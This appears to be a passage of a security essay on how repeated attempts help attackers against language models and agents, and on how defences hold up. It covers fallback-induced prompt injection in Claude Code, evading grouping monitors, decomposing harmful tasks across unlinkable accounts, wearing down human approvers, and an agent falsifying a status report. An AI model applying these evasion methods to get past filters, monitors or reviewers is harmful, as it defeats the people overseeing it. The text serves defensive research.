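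Whether this was a prompt injection is debatable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog note, agreed with a reader that it was not a classic one, because the agent never obeyed a hidden instruction. Its surroundings misled it instead. A filter that searches for planted instructions would probably miss such an attack.

The closest parallel to POODLE is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8* (veganmosfet, 2026). Hostile content set off Fable 5's safety filter, and Claude Code automatically continued with the older Opus 4.8, which ran the attacker's code in all ten trials. The researcher had turned off permission checks and did not test Fable 5 without the switch to Opus 4.8, so we can't tell how much the older model helped the attacker. It may have helped somewhat, since Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5 on the IPI benchmark. *Agentic AI tools now need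 real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports another demonstration, in which Claude Code ran hostile code while trying to fix an error.

A fallback can also make a system more cautious. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An attacker who deliberately triggers these blocks doesn't switch the system to a weaker model or tool, though the user might still approve a bad action by mistake.

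### How far the comparison goes

| Case | How the attacker causes more tries | What stays the same | What a failure reveals | Does the retry lower protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hacking Blind* | By crashing a worker | The canary and memory addresses | That one value of a byte is wrong | No |
| POODLE | By breaking a connection | The cookie | Very little | Yes, the protocol is older |
| *LoopTrap* | By making the task seem unfinished | The planted text | Nothing during the run | No |
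| Claude Code (Rehberger, veganmosfet) | By causing an error or a block | The hostile content | At most what the attacker's own server can observe | Yes, if the new tool or model is less guarded |

The byte-by-byte method does not carry over to jailbreaks, because there is no single hidden string to find. Many wordings may work, and an attacker can rarely tell from a refusal that part of a wording was right. The feedback is also noisy, since the same request to a model may fail 99 times and then succeed, whereas a wrong canary byte reliably crashes the worker.

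Suppose one wording of a prompt works 1% of the time and another works 2%. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt succeeds would need about 2,300 attempts with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The attacker would almost certainly get a harmful answer long before that. To improve a prompt before the first success, an attacker needs to see more than success or failure, such as the text of the replies, which PAIR uses, or the model's internals, which GCG uses.

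If an agent saves its progress, the average number of tries an attacker needs could still change from a product over the steps to a sum. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with an independent 10% chance of success. If every failure makes the agent start over, the attacker needs an average of 10,000 runs. If the agent keeps the completed steps and retries only the one that failed, the attacker needs an average of 40 tries at single steps. Saved progress also reduces the number of tries an honest user needs.

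Fresh randomness also works differently in a language model. Each new sample gives the attacker the same chance of success, p, and the developer can only estimate p by testing, whereas engineers can calculate in advance that each guess at a new canary has a one in 72 quadrillion chance of being right. Restarting an agent may clear hostile text from its context, but the new run uses the same trained model, with the same weak spots.

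Marking a fallback is also harder for agents. In POODLE, the attacker sits between a browser and an honest server, and the server can check a downgrade against the versions it supports and refuse it if it is unnecessary. When an agent visits a hostile website, the attacker controls the server, so no honest party at the other end can object when the agent switches tools. When the switch is between two models, the company that runs them knows why it happened and could warn the second model. But safety filters also block legitimate work, so the warning alone would not show whether the second model should refuse.

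## Defences tested against repeated attempts

A defence can lower the attacker's chance of success on each attempt, limit the number of attempts, use early failures to make later attempts harder, or limit the damage one success can do. Many products combine these measures, which differ greatly in how well they work against repeated attempts.

### Lowering the chance per attempt

To have a probability q of at least one success, an attacker needs

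N = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For small p this is close to −log(1 − q)/p, which is why a tenfold cut in p makes the attacker need about ten times as many attempts.

A defence that cuts p tenfold on every request gives little protection when attempts are cheap. Hughes and colleagues' run on GPT-4o cost $9, and the same result against such a defence would have cost them about $90.

Testing with one attempt per request overstates the protection from a defence that only lowers the success rate of each attempt. Random letter changes succeed against GPT-4.1-mini on about 15% of single attempts, and a defence that cut this rate tenfold would bring it down to 1.5%. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts per request would then succeed roughly as often as with 100 attempts before, and would still break about 77% of requests.

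### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and doing so for longer can make them harder to trick. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, January 2025) tested this idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, in which an automated attacker wrote text meant to make it answer 42. The attacker had up to 25 attempts and could learn from its failures. In most tasks with a clear right answer, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

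Longer reasoning didn't clearly help with forbidden requests. The automated attacker usually found a wording that worked within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the attacker could remove the signs of bad intent and get general information that the model's rules might allow. Longer reasoning did slow human attackers, but it only about doubled the average number of attempts they needed, from 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning levels to 22.6 at the highest. If their attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt, p, fell from about 9% to about 4%.

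Later tests gave mixed results. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning limit of 12 open models from 100 tokens to 16,000. Helped by a prompt that told it to ignore planted instructions, one of the models, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of them to about 75%. An attacker would then succeed on about 25% of single attempts, but at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 68% of the time. On harmful requests, the extra reasoning again made no clear difference.

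Longer reasoning can even help attackers if they can read it. Each extra token is another chance for a secret or a dangerous detail to appear, and Wu and colleagues use the repeated-attempts formula, 1 − (1 − p)^L, for the risk over L tokens. When they checked the reasoning itself for unwanted content, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. This may be harmless if the model only mentions the instruction, but it matters if the reasoning contains a password.

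Two reports from 2026 found that reasoning could make a model less safe. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* used 224 adversarial prompts in Korean and found that thinking mode raised attack success on A.X K2, but not on every model compared. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* reports that thinking made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly all scenarios. Developers therefore need to measure the effect on their own model before they count longer reasoning as a defence.

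### Voting over altered inputs

*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a defence that makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each and collects the model's replies. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. This works well against strings like those GCG finds, because they often stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, and attacks developed against SmoothLLM did no better than those developed against an undefended model.

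Majority voting helps only if the attack fails on most of the altered copies of the prompt, and a jailbreak in ordinary language may survive a few typos. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) compared several detectors on hand-written jailbreaks, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SmoothLLM scored from about 0.5 to 0.999, depending on the jailbreak.

The defence is also weaker at large N because it draws new random changes every time, so an attacker who resends the same prompt gets a new vote. If each vote has a 0.5% chance of favouring the attacker, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. A developer could fix the changes for each text so that the same prompt always gets the same vote, but the attacker could then get a new vote by changing a word, as with temperature 0.

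The extra copies make answers slower or more expensive for ordinary users, and typos in their requests can make the answers worse. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce this loss of quality by rewording requests without changing their meaning. A newer version, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), includes a test of PAIR run directly against the defended model, and rightly treats this as more rigorous than replaying prompts prepared on an undefended model.

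### Limits on the number of attempts

A cap on attempts works best when each attempt is already unlikely to succeed. With a limit of ten attempts, an attack that works 30% of the time still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that works 0.1% of the time has a 1% chance. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) likewise found that limiting attempts protected stronger models considerably and weaker ones very little. On OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, most of the attacker's gains came between 10 and 50 attempts, so a cap of 50 would have prevented few of them. In Franco's tests of the Fable models, about half of the tree search's successes came in the first of its three rounds, so a cap on later rounds would not stop those.

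A rate limit slows an attacker but doesn't stop them. Someone with a 0.1% chance per attempt and a limit of 50 attempts a day reaches an even chance of success in two weeks. Banning accounts is a stronger defence. If a service bans a user after ten blocked attempts, the same attacker has a 1% chance per account and needs about 70 accounts for an even chance, so the ban adds roughly the price of those accounts to the cost of the attack.

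Bans also affect innocent people. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.35% of harmless requests, about 3 in 1,000 people who each send 1,000 harmless requests would be blocked at least ten times by chance. In practice, the filter would probably make more errors on people such as security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. No one appears to have published measurements of how much bans or rate limits reduce attack success on a real service.

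### Linking attempts across accounts

An attacker who opens a new account may still send requests that resemble the old ones. Most safety filters miss the resemblance because they check each request separately. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that groups requests from all users by meaning. When a group reaches five requests, a second model checks them together. If it classifies them as an attack, the defence blocks every later request in that group.

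The researchers used 35 HarmBench requests, most chosen because they were hard to get past a filter. An attack counted as successful if the defence let the harmful request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. One of the attacks, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), uses no feedback except whether the filter blocked each query.

| Attack | Maximum queries per request | Success against ordinary filter | Success with grouping |
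|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts, no refinement | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |

Grouping works by making most of the attempts useless. In another test on ten easier requests, the second model flagged BPJ's group within the first five queries, and the rest of the 30,000-query budget achieved nothing.

Repeated attempts still helped attackers who varied their prompts more. A tuned version of PAIR succeeded on about 26% of requests, and on 49% with ten times the budget. Better instructions for the filter cut the tuned attack's success to zero on the 15 requests tested, but attackers who adapted to the grouping succeeded on up to 100% of requests.

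The defence raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. Sabolić and colleagues expect a higher figure in real traffic, because they removed borderline requests from their sample. Attackers can also trigger blocks to disrupt the service. In one test, an attacker who sent 0.1% of the traffic added about five percentage points to the share of harmless requests blocked.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced the grouping method to catch hacking campaigns spread over many accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. These figures may overstate how well both monitors work, because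 a campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it, even a late one. The grouping method added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, but its advantage over judging conversations separately shrank as harmless traffic grew.

The monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, which surprised its designers. Six testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names over two months. They reused variants of the same jailbreaks under different names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions.

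Attackers can respond by sending requests that look like everyone else's. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study harmful tasks that an attacker can split into harmless-looking pieces. The attacker requests the pieces from accounts that the service cannot connect, then combines the answers elsewhere. If nothing visible separates these requests from ordinary ones for the same pieces, even an ideal defender can't push success on the most exposed task below

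1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]),

or zero if this is negative. Here β is the share of ordinary requests for the pieces that the defender blocks, and R is the number of attempts allowed at each piece. To get d, take the least requested piece of each task and add up their shares of the ordinary requests.

For 91 tasks with 365 equally popular pieces, d is about 0.25. If a defender blocks 1% of ordinary requests, the attacker succeeds at least 96% of the time with one attempt per piece, and at least 99.2% with five. To stop every attack, the defender would have to block 25% of ordinary requests with one attempt per piece and 62% with five. The second figure is higher partly because blocked customers also retry. In both cases, 25% of customers would never get an answer.

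Feedback from blocks makes defence harder. The attacker learns which wording or account to abandon, but the service does not learn whether it stopped an attacker or a customer. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who learned from blocks succeeded 99.4% of the time, versus 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. They suggest reliable identity checks, or a real burden on creating new identities and retrying. Honest users would face these measures too. The proof does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because each attempt asks for something forbidden, which a filter can look for.

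### Many victims and fast patches

Per-account limits do little against an attacker who plants text on a public page and waits for many agents to read it. The company running the agents can reduce the number of victims by detecting the first hijack and blocking the page for everyone. If visits are spread evenly over ten days and the company blocks the page after one day, the expected number of victims falls by 90%.

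*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested fast patching against jailbreaks. The researchers took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a model write 1,000 similar prompts for each kind, and trained a filter on those prompts. Average attack success fell more than 240-fold on new prompts of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on variants the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

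A persistent attacker can succeed even after a 15-fold cut in a jailbreak's success rate. A jailbreak that worked 30% of the time would then work 2% of the time, which still gives an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Patching also depends on someone detecting the first success. Peng and colleagues warn that patching may be inadequate where a single harmful output can cause serious damage.

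Patching is also hard to test fairly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer who patches every 24 hours. A tester who finds a jailbreak could use it on a list of prepared requests before the next patch, while a real attacker would ask a few questions and then spend time acting on the answers. The paper suggests patching during the test every 24 hours or after as many queries as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first.

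### Limiting what one success can do

An agent that obeys an attacker does no damage if other software blocks the action. Aljumaily and colleagues compared blocking actions in this way with defences that try to stop the model from obeying. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, as agents in a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools.

The defences applied to the model were a guardrail (a warning in the prompt), spotlighting (marks around untrusted text) and a detector (the same model, prompted to look for attacks). The monitor is ordinary code that compares each proposed action with what the user's task requires. If the task is to summarise a file, for example, the monitor blocks an email to a stranger even if the model keeps trying to send it.

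The table shows success rates after one and ten attempts for an attacker who uses the best of several attack types against each defence. The last two columns show how often the agent completed its task when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model | Tasks completed, 1.5B | Tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 50% | 99% |
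| Guardrail | 67% → 91% | 77% → 85% | 59% | 100% |
| Guardrail and spotlighting | 52% → 84% | 44% → 60% | 54% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 21% → 38% | 0% → 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Monitor | 4% → 8% | 8% → 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 44% | 100% |

The researchers measured the success rate on each task and used it to calculate the figures for ten attempts, rather than running ten attempts in a row. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent.

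The monitor's 8% comes from one of 13 tasks, in which the agent writes a status report. The monitor allows the agent to write the report but can't check whether it is true, so the attacker can make the agent falsify it. The other 12 attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them, because the code blocks the action every time.

The 7B model's zero success rate with spotlighting and the detector is less certain. None of the 156 attacks succeeded, but that result is just compatible with a true success rate of 2%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success. On the 1.5B model, 21% of attacks got past the same defence on a single attempt, and 38% did within ten attempts.

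These results cover two small models and a fixed set of attacks, and nobody tried to design attacks to evade the detector or the monitor. The monitor also had an advantage because its permissions matched the rules the researchers used to define a violation. A company would have to write its own permissions, and mistakes would leave gaps. In a separate check of 33 harmful attack variants, a simple list of permitted tools let through 27, basic checks on details such as addresses let through 18, hardened checks let through six, and the task-specific monitor let through one. An attacker who keeps varying the details can find such gaps, so a poorly written monitor also becomes less effective as N grows.

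### Caps on approval requests

A person might spot a false report that a monitor would allow, but Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval only in simulation. They assumed that each earlier request made the reviewer 7% less likely to catch the next bad action, so an attacker who faced no monitor could make repeated requests until the reviewer was more likely to miss one. They then added a cap, after which the software rejected all further requests in the same episode.

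| Approval requests allowed | Episodes with a severe harmful action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

In this simulation, a cap of two had almost no effect on ordinary users, but the attacker still got a severe action approved more than a third of the time. When the monitor checked actions first, no severe action got through, with or without a cap. The reviewer then blocked some of the milder actions that the monitor allowed, which cut the attacker's overall success from 23% to 9%, but it had to answer about 0.6 requests per ordinary task.

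### Retries that stay safe

A limit on retries hurts attackers more than ordinary users if the user's task usually works. Suppose a system reduces its limit from ten tries to two. A step that works on 90% of tries still succeeds 99% of the time, while an attack with a 1% chance per try falls from 9.6% to 2.0%. Users with hard tasks lose much more, since a step that works on only 10% of tries falls from a 65% chance of success to 19%. It is therefore better to restrict retries only where an attacker could benefit from them.

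| What went wrong | Safer response |
|---|---|
| The connection failed before the request reached the model | Retry with the same model and safeguards |
| The connection failed after an agent may have acted | Check what the agent did before retrying |
| A filter flagged a web page or document | Remove it and start again with a fresh context |
| The reply had the wrong format | Retry once or twice, before any action takes effect |
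| The model or a filter refused the request | Stop, or ask a person to review it |
| A monitor blocked an action | Let the agent propose another, up to a limit |

A network error that stops a request from reaching the model gives the attacker no output, so retrying is safe as long as the system doesn't switch to a less secure option. The POODLE attack worked because browsers retried failed connections with SSL 3.0, an older and weaker protocol. If the reply was lost on the way back, the agent may already have made a payment, and retrying without checking could make it twice.

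Removing hostile text protects the next try only if the filter found all of it. The agent also has to start over without its earlier notes, which may repeat the planted instruction. Wrongly removing a document can hurt users, because the agent may need it.

Running many attempts in parallel is reasonable when the runs can only propose actions. A coding agent can write ten versions of a program in isolated copies, with no network access and no passwords, and run the tests on each. The attacker then has to get a harmful version selected. The selected version still needs a check before anyone uses it, because a program can pass the tests and still be unsafe.

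Deciding whether to retry refusals involves the hardest trade-off. If a filter wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, one automatic retry reduces that to 0.04%, but it also nearly doubles a rare attack's chance of success. Sending refusals to a person avoids the automatic retry, but it takes longer and needs its own cap.

Retrying after a monitor blocks an action carries less risk, because the monitor's code returns the same result whenever the agent proposes the same action in the same circumstances. The attacker can gain only by finding a variant that the monitor allows, and a limit on blocked actions per task restricts that search. The software should enforce the limit and count tries across all its layers, because retries at one layer multiply those at the next.
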